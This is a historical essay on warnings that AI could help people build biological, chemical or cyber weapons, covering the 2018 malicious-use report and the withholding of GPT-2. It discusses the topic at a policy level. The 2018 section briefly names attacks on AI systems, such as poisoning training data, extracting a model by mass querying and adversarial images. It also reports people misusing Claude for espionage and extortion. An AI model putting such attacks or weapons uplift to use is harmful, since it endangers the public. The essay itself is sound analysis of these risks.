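# Early warnings about AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and the scepticism they met

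## What the warnings were about, and why earlier alarms had lost credit

From 2018 on, some AI researchers, biologists and security analysts warned that artificial intelligence would help people make biological and chemical weapons or carry out severe cyberattacks. At the time, no AI model could help much with either. Many colleagues called the warnings speculative or exaggerated, and some thought them self-serving, since several came from companies that sold the technology. The argument continued in 2026, but by then both sides could cite experiments and incidents, whereas earlier they had relied mostly on analogy.

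The sceptics had a good deal of historical evidence for their doubts. Since the 1990s, officials and experts had predicted mass-casualty terrorism and crippling attacks on computer networks, but the catastrophes they predicted had not happened. Many informed people had grown tired of such warnings well before they involved AI.

### Weapons of mass destruction, and how cyberattacks joined them

The term "weapon of mass destruction" normally covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which officials shorten to CBRN. Radiological weapons are devices that spread radioactive material. The term describes the worst such weapons could do. But the best-known chemical attack by a terrorist group, the release of the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed fewer people than a single gunman killed at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

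Cyberattacks fall outside the usual definition, but the American military has considered broadening it. Benjamin Hatch, in *Defining a Class of Offensive Destructive Cyber Weapons*, recounts how the Joint Chiefs of Staff put a broader term, "Weapons of Mass Destruction or Effect", into a footnote of the 2004 National Military Strategy to include attacks that disrupt more than they destroy. AI policy later grouped cyberattacks with CBRN weapons in a similar way. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked in January 2025, singled out models that could make CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to build or could enable powerful offensive cyber operations. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same definition. *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people,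 or does more than a billion dollars of damage, in which a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) either gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

Grouping cyber and biological attacks together makes sense if expertise is what attackers lack in both cases. But someone who writes malicious code can test it on a computer straight away, while someone with a plan for a biological weapon still has to make it work with living organisms in a laboratory.

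### The wish and the skill

Most of the warnings rest on the argument that very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, very few know how, and even fewer have both the motive and the knowledge. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from early 2026, cites the version that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just given in an essay. Amodei argued that a powerful AI for rent would make its intelligence available to malicious but otherwise average people. There may be many of them, he wrote, and if killing millions became easy, sooner or later one of them would do it. People who already had the expertise might also do more damage. On this view, everyone has been protected so far because so few people have both the motive and the ability, and AI could increase their number without making anybody more malicious.

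Testing the argument means measuring uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than without it. If beginners with a cookbook make a decent soufflé three times in ten, and six times in ten when they can also question a chatbot, the uplift is 30 percentage points. The figure would be different for trained cooks, or for beginners without a cookbook.

Dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A satellite-navigation receiver, for example, can guide a hiker or a missile. Most equipment and knowledge in biology is dual-use, so governments cannot restrict it the way they restrict enriched uranium.

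Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. A podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, gives an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western laboratories could not match, and some in the West assumed the Soviets had made them up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a visiting Russian showed a British laboratory how to grease the thread with skin oil instead of animal grease, by running it behind an ear or under the nose. Even after seeing this, the British needed about a year to get the same results.

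The warnings concerned two kinds of AI. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and answer questions in words and code. Biological design tools learn from biological data and do narrower jobs, such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing a new protein. The best known, AlphaFold, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. Language models might help people who know rather little, while design tools mostly help experts who want to do something new. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of the results. By 2026 the distinction between the two kinds of AI was starting to blur, as language models learned to operate other software for their users.

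The reasoning is older than any of these systems. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, because they required knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. Soon afterwards the British astronomer Martin Rees bet that by the end of 2020 a single instance of bioterrorism or biological error would cause a million casualties, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him. Covid-19 passed that number before the deadline, but scientists still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident, so the pandemic did not clearly settle the bet.

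### Alarms that came to little

Aum Shinrikyo, the apocalyptic Japanese cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, wanted to kill on a vast scale and had far more resources than most terrorists. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was ready to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

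*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Philipp Bleek, describes the cult's failed biological attacks, drawing on interviews that a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, held with cult members, some of them on death row. In 1990 the cult sent out trucks to spray what it hoped was botulinum toxin near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. An anthrax attack in 1993 led neighbours to complain about the smell and apparently killed some birds and pets, but harmed no people. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, decided that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

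Rosenau (2001) wrote in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that Aum's failure with biological weapons suggested mass-casualty bioterrorism was much harder than many people had alleged. This lesson applies less to chemical weapons. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow the recipe. Aum's sarin did work, and killed 13 or 14 people depending on the count. Bleek found the biological failure only partly reassuring, because it owed as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, a later group might bungle less, and Aum had kept trying after each failure.

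In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax reached American journalists and members of Congress and killed five people. No biological attack in modern US history has killed more. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher at a US government laboratory, had sent them, but he died before any trial. Sceptics could point out that the attack killed few people and, on the FBI's account, took one of the country's leading specialists to carry out. But the same account also described exactly the kind of person the warnings were about, someone with both the skill and the desire to carry out an attack.

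The letters came weeks after the attacks of September 11 and helped to persuade the Bush administration that terrorists might soon have weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over an arsenal that turned out not to exist. Official warnings about such weapons lost much of their authority, but they continued. In December 2008 a commission under two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent, declared that a terrorist attack with such a weapon was more likely than not somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon would more likely be biological than nuclear. The WMD Commission (2010) restated the forecast in its final report. When the date passed, Al Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, pointed out that no such attack on America had taken place. The forecast is hard to refute, because it covered the whole world and applied only if governments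 failed to act with great urgency, but no mass-casualty biological attack had happened anywhere. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq had set off a series of crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, before the commission made its forecast, but the deaths came from the explosions rather than the gas.

Some specialists began to reconsider what they had been teaching. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, the infectious-disease physician Amesh Adalja (2015) admitted that he had said "countless times" in lectures that the threat was growing because techniques were getting simpler and dangerous organisms were everywhere. Others still held this view. In the same month, Daniel Gerstein, a former under secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, wrote that the world was one rogue microbiologist away from a potentially devastating attack. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues,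 2016), a published debate among security scholars, Philip Egert quoted that line as an example of the mistaken view and replied that no research project or weapons programme, by a state or by terrorists, had ever put the world on such a course.

Computer security had its own recurring warning, of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack that would cripple power grids and other infrastructure. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the comparison through American public debate from 1991 to 2016 and found that the attack was always described as imminent. An article from the same study, C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), called this rhetoric a dangerous distraction but accepted that infrastructure needed better protection. The Russian hacking of 2016 targeted an election campaign and did not cut off power. Lawson was still among the critics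 when the debate turned to AI hacking in 2026.

Sceptics of the cyber warnings had a much larger record of attacks to reason from than sceptics of the biological ones. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that cyberattacks, successful and failed, make up a huge sample, while there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. Sceptics about hacking could therefore point to a great many attacks, few of them anywhere near catastrophic, but sceptics about bioterrorism had to explain why attacks had been so rare.

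### The case from tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave the most developed account in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2012 article that she followed with a book of the same name in 2014. She disputed the assumption that anyone with the organisms, the published science and the equipment can make a weapon. She thought analysts had borrowed it from the nuclear field, where the main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. Biological materials are comparatively easy to get, but living things are hard to handle because they change with their surroundings and with the person working on them, and experience with one organism helps little with the next.

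She and her colleague Kathleen Vogel interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers, and she recounts several of the cases to Hear This Idea. A Soviet institute founded in the 1970s recruited leading virologists and had experienced people from another facility train them, but they still took about five years to learn weapons work. American veterans thought it had taken them two decades to know their materials well enough. In another case, one Soviet institute sent a sample and 400 pages of documentation to a second institute so that it could begin production. The second institute failed for two years, then asked the original team to come in person. It needed three more years and ended up with a different product from the one in the documents.

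Secrecy made matters worse, especially for small programmes. Managers who fear discovery keep their staff apart, so someone with a problem may never meet the colleague who has solved it. They also prefer loyalty to competence; in South Africa, a dentist ended up running one of the facilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a Russian veteran whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. The veteran said that of course they could, and that it was easy. She then asked the veteran to take her through the whole process. At every stage the veteran thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and concluded that it was perhaps not so simple.

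This evidence has limits. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's strict definition of success requires a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and only the United States and the Soviet Union met it. In her introduction to the 2016 debate, Lynn Eden noted that the Soviet programme, though inefficient, produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also did not treat the barrier as permanent. When another participant suggested letting hostile groups waste their money on an unachievable goal, she answered, as Eden and colleagues record, that biological weapons were very difficult but not unfeasible, and that what fails in one setting may succeed in another.

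She was still doubtful about AI. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarised her view as being that new tools do not remove the knowledge barrier, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. She liked to cite Libya, which bought equipment for enriching uranium and left it in its delivery crates because nobody there knew how to use it. When her interviewer asked about an automated assistant that could look at a dish of cells and tell a novice whether they were healthy, she did not think a machine could hold that sort of knowledge. But she declined to say that AI would never help anyone make a weapon, and complained that people debating new technology jump to extremes when they should ask how much a given tool helps a given user.

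Her book distinguishes between two kinds of tacit knowledge. Some could in principle be written down, if somebody noticed it and took the trouble; the secret of the greased thread, for example, can be explained in one sentence. Other skills rest on unconscious habits or are too complex to describe. A language model that had learned from enough laboratory notes and troubleshooting advice might plausibly pass on the first kind. It is much harder to see how text could convey the second, and nobody knew how much of the barrier consisted of each.

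### How much a quiet record proves

People who kept warning replied that the rarity of attacks when they required more skill says little about what happens once the required skill falls. Consider two hypothetical worlds. In the first, 1,000 people want to carry out a biological massacre and one in 10,000 of them has the ability. In the second, only ten people want to and one in 100 has the ability. Each world has an average of 0.1 capable attackers and could go decades without an attack, so people could not tell from that record which world they lived in. If a new tool then raises the share with the ability to one in ten, the first world has 100 capable attackers and the second has one.

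Sceptics answer that there is some evidence for the second world. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Batalis observed that having the skill does not mean wanting to use it. This is a fair point, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from tacit knowledge. If ordinary biologists could build a weapon and do not, then the wish must be very rare, and making the skill easier to acquire would change little. If they could not build one without years of special training, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews suggest, their restraint is weaker evidence about what people would do if it became easy. Aum Shinrikyo shows at least that an organised, well-funded group can have the wish. Batalis herself thought there were too few cases to show whether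 people are stopped from using biological weapons by a lack of knowledge or by something else.

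## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first long warnings about the misuse of AI, and it dealt almost entirely with hackers, drones and propaganda. It examined how to forecast, prevent and limit the harm that people might do with AI on purpose. The report was based largely on discussions at "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, chaired by Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The 36 participants included specialists in AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and practicable. A year later 26 people, 16 of whom had been at the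 workshop, published the 100-page report.

The authors, listed in order of contribution, came from 14 institutions. Eleven worked at the two institutes that had supplied the chairs, both of which study threats to humanity's survival. Jack Clark, the third author, was at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Helen Toner, the fourth, was at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Others came from universities such as Yale and Stanford, from the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think-tank), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (which campaigns for civil liberties online) and from Endgame, a computer-security company. Dario Amodei, listed last, was also at OpenAI. He and Clark helped to found Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI had no AI model for sale in 2018, so it is hard to read this particular warning as advertising.

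The report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, by February 2023. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and wars that autonomous weapons might set off by mistake.

### From the properties of AI to changes in attacks

Brundage and colleagues called AI dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence. A program that looks for software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. The report then listed the properties of AI that matter for security.

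AI systems are often efficient, meaning that a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. They are also often scalable, meaning that more computing power or more copies allow the task to be done many more times. Facial recognition is both, since a government can connect one program to many cameras for much less than it would cost to hire people to watch them. AI can exceed human ability, as it had at chess and Go. It spreads quickly, since other programmers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. It can also make its users more anonymous and put more distance between them and their victims. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. For example, slight changes to a picture of a stop sign that wouldn't mislead a human driver can cause a car's software to misread it.

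*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* concluded from these properties that existing threats would expand, new ones would appear, and the typical attack would change in character.

Existing threats expand because a cheap system can replace skilled labour. More people can then carry out a given attack, existing attackers can strike more often, and victims who were once not worth the trouble become worthwhile. This is a general form of the argument about the wish and the skill, but Brundage and colleagues thought AI might strengthen the wish too, since people who expect to stay anonymous and need not look at their victims have less to restrain them. As evidence they pointed out that military drone pilots often develop post-traumatic stress, even though they are far from their targets. That shows that killing at a distance still disturbs those who do it, but it is weak evidence that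 squeamishness stops many would-be attackers.

Two of the properties create new threats. Because AI can exceed human ability, an attacker could use it to do things that no person can, such as steering every drone in a large swarm. AI systems also have peculiar weaknesses, which expose anyone who relies on them to attack. If thousands of vehicles run the same software, a single trick might make them all fail.

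*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more often aimed at AI systems themselves. Its main example was phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy to get money or information. Spear phishing, which is tailored to one victim, works better but takes research and careful writing, so criminals have had to choose between a few good attempts and many poor ones.

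Suppose, for illustration, that a fraudster needs two hours to prepare a tailored message, which fools one recipient in ten. The fraudster can also send a million identical messages for almost nothing, and these fool one recipient in 100,000. Forty hours of tailoring would produce two victims and one mass mailing would produce ten, so the mass mailing pays better. If software could tailor all million messages, they would produce 1,000 victims even if they fooled only one recipient in 1,000.

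The calculation assumes that defences stay as they are, and the authors concluded that these changes would follow unless people developed adequate defences. Some defences, such as spam filters and malware detectors, already used machine learning. The authors did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead in the long run, and they said they still disagreed about a good deal.

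### The digital forecasts

For attacks on computers, the authors sketched eight uses of AI:

- tailored phishing messages, and later chatbots that win a victim's trust in long conversations;
- faster discovery of vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker can use) and faster writing of exploits (the code that uses them);
- hacking tools that choose targets, avoid detection and adapt to what the target does;
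- crowds of programs that behave like human visitors and overwhelm a website;
- automation of criminals' routine work, such as handling payments and talking to ransomware victims;
- ranking of victims by their wealth and willingness to pay;
- tampering with AI products through their training data;
- copying of a company's AI model by sending it large numbers of questions.

Two short stories went with the list. In one, an AI system works out from a security manager's online profile that she likes model trains, and she opens an infected brochure about them. In the other, a criminal group uses AI to keep finding new exploits for the ransomware program WannaLaugh, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to get their files back.

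Brundage and colleagues said that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts, that some might not be technically possible within five years, and that others might be possible but never happen. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. Their evidence came from demonstrations by security researchers, including a system that wrote tailored tweets and got many Twitter users to click on a link. They also acknowledged that the program that won a 2016 hacking contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had done badly against human experts.

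Most of the forecasts had not come true by the report's own deadline of February 2023. ChatGPT had then been public for less than three months. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had predicted phishing with fluent, personal messages in languages the sender did not speak. ChatGPT could already write such messages, but criminals were only starting to experiment with it. Better evidence came in 2024, when a team led by Fred Heiding reported that fully automated phishing messages got 54% of recipients to click, about as many as messages written by human experts. The report had been more cautious about impostors in video calls, predicting them only "perhaps eventually". Early in 2024 Hong Kong police described a case in which an employee paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

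The forecast about finding software vulnerabilities took longer to come true. In early 2023 automated searching still relied largely on fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program many varied inputs to see what breaks it. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model was finding serious flaws in widely used software. The report correctly predicted this ability but was less accurate about the kind of AI that would provide it. In the WannaLaugh story, neural networks improve fuzzing in roughly the way that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, picked out promising positions. Avin similarly suggested in the BBC's *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn* that hackers could use technology like AlphaGo to find new exploits. Mythos is a large language model, a kind of system the 2018 forecasts hardly mention.

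More capable hacking tools also arrived after the deadline. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. Three months earlier, the company had described an extortionist who used Claude to go through stolen financial records and decide how much to demand. That case fits both the forecast about routine work and the one about willingness to pay.

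The remaining forecasts are harder to score. Up to 2023, it was mainly researchers who tampered with training data or copied models, to show that it was possible. In 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training a model on the answers of OpenAI's own, but Brundage and colleagues had meant a stricter kind of copying, in which someone works out a model's internal parameters. Websites do get crowds of automated visitors, but their owners often cannot tell whether these use AI or a simple script. Brundage and colleagues had noted in 2018 that investigators might struggle to distinguish AI from human labour or ordinary automation.

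The report gave similar space to physical attacks, mostly with drones and other robots, and to political ones, such as surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake video. Some of this was already happening. The Islamic State had used hobby drones in attacks, and face-swapped "deepfake" videos were spreading online as the report neared completion.

### One mention of biological weapons

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* uses the words "biological weapons" once in its 100 pages, in an appendix that lists earlier technologies that had raised dual-use worries: chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology. The report suggests that people thinking about rules for AI might learn from how governments and scientists had handled these.

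Biology comes up a few more times, always as an example of how scientists can govern risky research. The report praises the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, where biologists promoted a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA. It also praises the debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous in order to understand threats better. Weapons of mass destruction appear in one sentence of the strategic analysis. The report argues that governments and large companies have the most to lose and would adopt defences first, so the most massive kind of harm, "such as attack on WMD facilities", is also the least likely. This refers to attacks on places that hold such weapons. The report does not discuss whether AI might help someone make one, and none of its scenarios involves a pathogen or a chemical weapon.

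The choice of experts probably explains part of this. Only one workshop participant, Guy Collyer of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction, came from an organization with biological risk in its name, and Collyer was not among the authors. The five-year limit also mattered, since no language model in early 2018 could give useful answers about laboratory work. But the authors missed a development within those five years, when scientists reported in 2022 that a drug-discovery model had proposed thousands of toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. The best-known warnings about chatbots and biological weapons came in 2023, just after the five years ended.

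The 2018 report already contains the reasoning behind those later warnings, but applies it to other weapons. In the discussion of physical attacks, Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would let people with little skill do things that used to require a lot of it, and gave the example of a self-aiming sniper rifle. Clark (2018) came closer to the subject in *Import AI #83*, a newsletter issue that presented the work to AI researchers, by remarking that people can use a laboratory bench to make cures or poisons. But Clark was comparing AI to laboratory benches, axes and electricity to show that people misuse nearly every important technology. The 2018 report is good evidence that some experts foresaw AI-assisted hacking, but no evidence that they foresaw AI-assisted bioterrorism.

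### Alarm in the press and shrugs from the security trade

A dramatic announcement helped the report get wide press coverage. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* described a "clear and present danger" and gave a horizon of five to ten years, although the report covered only technology plausible within five. The Saudi Gazette's *Experts sound alarm over ‘malicious use’ of AI* (2018) opened with dictators, criminals and terrorists. The Week's *AI ripe for exploitation by criminals, experts warn* went further, saying that without new laws a major attack could come as soon as 2022, a prediction the report had not made. Even a sympathetic summary from the Future of Life Institute, which had helped pay for the work, was less cautious than the report. Cussins (2018) wrote in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* that AI-enabled attacks "will outpace traditional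 cyberattacks".

Some of the alarm came from the report's own authors rather than from journalists. In the university's announcement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the Cambridge authors, called AI "a game changer" and said that hype about it no longer outran fact. Brundage spoke of "superhuman hacking" in the same announcement. Both left out the qualifications that the report attaches to the same ideas.

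Some people in computer security were unimpressed. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company High-Tech Bridge, objected most clearly in Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*. Kolochenko said criminals already used simple machine learning, but it only sped up attacks that succeeded because organisations neglected basic security. Kolochenko added that defenders used AI too, and that developing it was long and expensive work that criminals usually could not afford. Kolochenko therefore expected AI to bring no substantial risk or revolution to the digital world for at least five years. Gizmodo's reporter called this forecast "a bit pie-in-the-sky".

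Kolochenko was largely right about timing, as the five years ended with few clear cases of AI changing what hackers could do. His argument about cost looks much weaker now, because it assumed that criminals would have to develop the AI themselves. Instead, large companies spent the money and then let anyone use the results, free or for a modest subscription. His point about basic security was sound, but it was hardly an objection to the report. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had itself said that most computer users remained vulnerable to even simple attacks.

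Others complained that there was nothing new in the report. In *Costly Plus 2-Day Workshop Tells Us What We Already Know*, a post on a security-training firm's website, Steve King rewrote the four main recommendations as commonplaces, such as not making policy without asking practitioners. The recommendations are easy to restate this way. The report called for policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, for AI researchers to take dual use seriously, for the field to borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and for more kinds of people to join the discussion. Much of this was familiar to security professionals, and the report presented it as borrowed from their field, but AI researchers did not necessarily know it in 2018. One of the practices the report most urged AI developers to adopt was red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its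 weaknesses. Leading AI companies later made it routine.

A deeper criticism came the day after OpenAI announced the report. The blog post *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018) pointed out that security professionals calculate risk from probability and impact, but the report estimated neither and relied on the word "plausible". Without such estimates, nobody can tell which of the eight digital threats to spend money on first, or measure later how wrong the forecasts were. The Graham-Talent commission's terrorism forecast had its faults, but it at least gave odds and a date. The post also suggested that three of the report's four recommendations amounted to a request for more research money. This is less fair, since none of the four mentions funding, though its authors did say elsewhere that extra money would help.

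The authors seem to have answered their critics only indirectly. *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, a September 2019 follow-up by Haydn Belfield, said that experts in AI policy, cybersecurity and machine learning had welcomed the report, that its authors had since advised several governments and companies, and that a House of Lords committee had drawn on it. Belfield did not address the complaint about probabilities. As a sign of threats to come, Belfield cited the drone at Gatwick airport that British police had failed to deal with for several days, although that incident did not require AI.

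### The proposals on openness

The most contentious suggestions concerned publication. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons. Computer-security researchers already give companies time to fix a flaw before describing it in public. But AI researchers usually put their papers online for anyone to read, often with the code, and many felt strongly about this. In 2018 there was a backlash against a new AI journal that planned to charge its readers.

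*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed several approaches for study. Researchers in sensitive areas might assess a result's risks before publication and then decide how much to release, from a rough description up to a trained model with instructions. Trusted organisations might share dangerous results only among themselves. Or a company might keep a model on its own computers and let customers use it under conditions, which the report called central access licensing. The company could then limit how fast anyone used the model and forbid harmful uses.

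Gizmodo's reporter found it implausible that developers would adopt a "culture of responsibility" and rethink openness, adding "good luck with that". The blogger who criticised the report was more sympathetic, and thought it significant that even the Electronic Frontier Foundation had put its name to doubts about making everything open by default.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence had itself set out the stronger objections. Openness lets researchers build on one another's work, and restrictions would also shut out people with good intentions. A company might cite security when it wanted to protect its commercial position, so anyone who withheld results should explain why in public. Central access would concentrate power in a few organisations, which some workshop participants considered the greatest threat from AI. The report also doubted that restrictions on code could fully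 succeed, since capable attackers could steal it. It warned against repeating the history of export controls on cryptography, which had been difficult to apply to something that consists of algorithms and runs on ordinary computers. For these reasons, the report offered its models for limiting openness as questions for research and did not recommend any of them outright.

OpenAI put the idea into practice within a year, when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In 2020 it released the successor, GPT-3, only through a paid online service, which amounted to central access licensing.

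## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version because people might misuse it. Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, had also worked on the 2018 report, which asked whether AI researchers should sometimes hold results back. Toby Shevlane, who studied the episode in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, knew of no earlier attempt to change how AI researchers share their work because of its risks.

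Although GPT-2 had nothing to do with weapons, OpenAI's decision to withhold it belongs in this history. It was apparently the first time a laboratory had acted on a warning about misuse, and people who doubted later warnings kept citing it as proof that such warnings were marketing.

GPT-2 only predicted the next word in a text, but by doing so repeatedly it could extend a sentence or two into a full page. In the best-known sample, OpenAI supplied an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued the story with an invented biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. The model was trained on eight million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

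OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), acknowledged the model's weaknesses. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. On technical subjects GPT-2 could do badly, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Nobody could have learned to make a weapon from GPT-2, and OpenAI did not suggest otherwise. It worried that people would use such models to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing, because a machine could produce deceptive text cheaply and in large quantities.

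### Nine months, four sizes

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, and kept back the training data and training code as well as the larger models. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what people did with them. The 355-million-parameter model came out that month, the 774-million one in August and the full model in November. (The first announcements gave slightly smaller figures for the three lesser versions.)

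Meanwhile, OpenAI let four university groups study the larger models under contract. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the delay was also meant to give the public time to become a little more sceptical of online text.

### The reaction among AI researchers

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the importance of ordinary work. Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued this in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Other groups had published similar models, including Google's BERT, in the previous year. Lipton thought GPT-2 was good work, but that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced something similar within a month or two, so keeping it private would achieve nothing. He had believed that fake text posed some risk since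 2015, when he trained a network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, but he thought a publicity campaign was the wrong way to start a serious discussion of it.

Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using talk of danger as clickbait. She told VentureBeat that secrecy would do little to stop malicious people from copying the model, and would mostly hurt students and academics who could not afford to train their own. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human might also spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop having babies. His comparison ignored scale, since one person can write only a limited number of fake reviews in a day.

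Critics were also angry that a laboratory with "open" in its name was closing its research. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described the announcement as the end of OpenAI's love affair with open source. Supporters of release pointed out that society had coped with Photoshop. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. Resentment grew because journalists had seen the large model first. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew of no outside researcher who had seen it.

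People who worked on AI policy liked the decision much better. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recalled in a retrospective on 2019 that they largely welcomed an attempt to develop rules for publishing risky research, even if this particular model was not especially risky. CSET works on AI policy itself, so its account partly describes its own colleagues. Some technical people came to a similar view. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought that staged release had done little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but questioned "all the fanfare".

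### Who called it too dangerous to release

OpenAI wrote that it was withholding GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications". It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement, and the stronger wording came from the press. *Wired* ran the headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the *Guardian* told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called the phrase an "overwrought headline".

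OpenAI still bears some of the blame for the headlines. According to The Next Web, it had emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo, and had mixed news about one model with reflections on the ethics of releasing models in general. Its representatives said afterwards that they had not meant GPT-2 was known to be dangerous, only that they could not be sure it was safe. The difference is real, but headlines were unlikely to preserve it. By withholding the model for fear of misuse, OpenAI had more or less said that releasing it would be too risky for the moment. The headlines left out OpenAI's doubts and the fact that the danger was mostly spam and fake news.

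### What OpenAI's staff were trying to do

Shevlane's thesis is the best evidence on whether the warning was sincere. Between 2019 and 2021 he held 42 interviews with 37 people, some from OpenAI and others researchers at universities and companies. Most of the researchers he emailed never replied, and he suspected that those who did were unusually interested in risk. His interviews are therefore a good guide to the reasons people gave, but not to how common each reason was.

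A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described growing unease inside the company during 2018. Staff who tried the model began calling it "deepfakes for text", and someone urged Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good the model had become.

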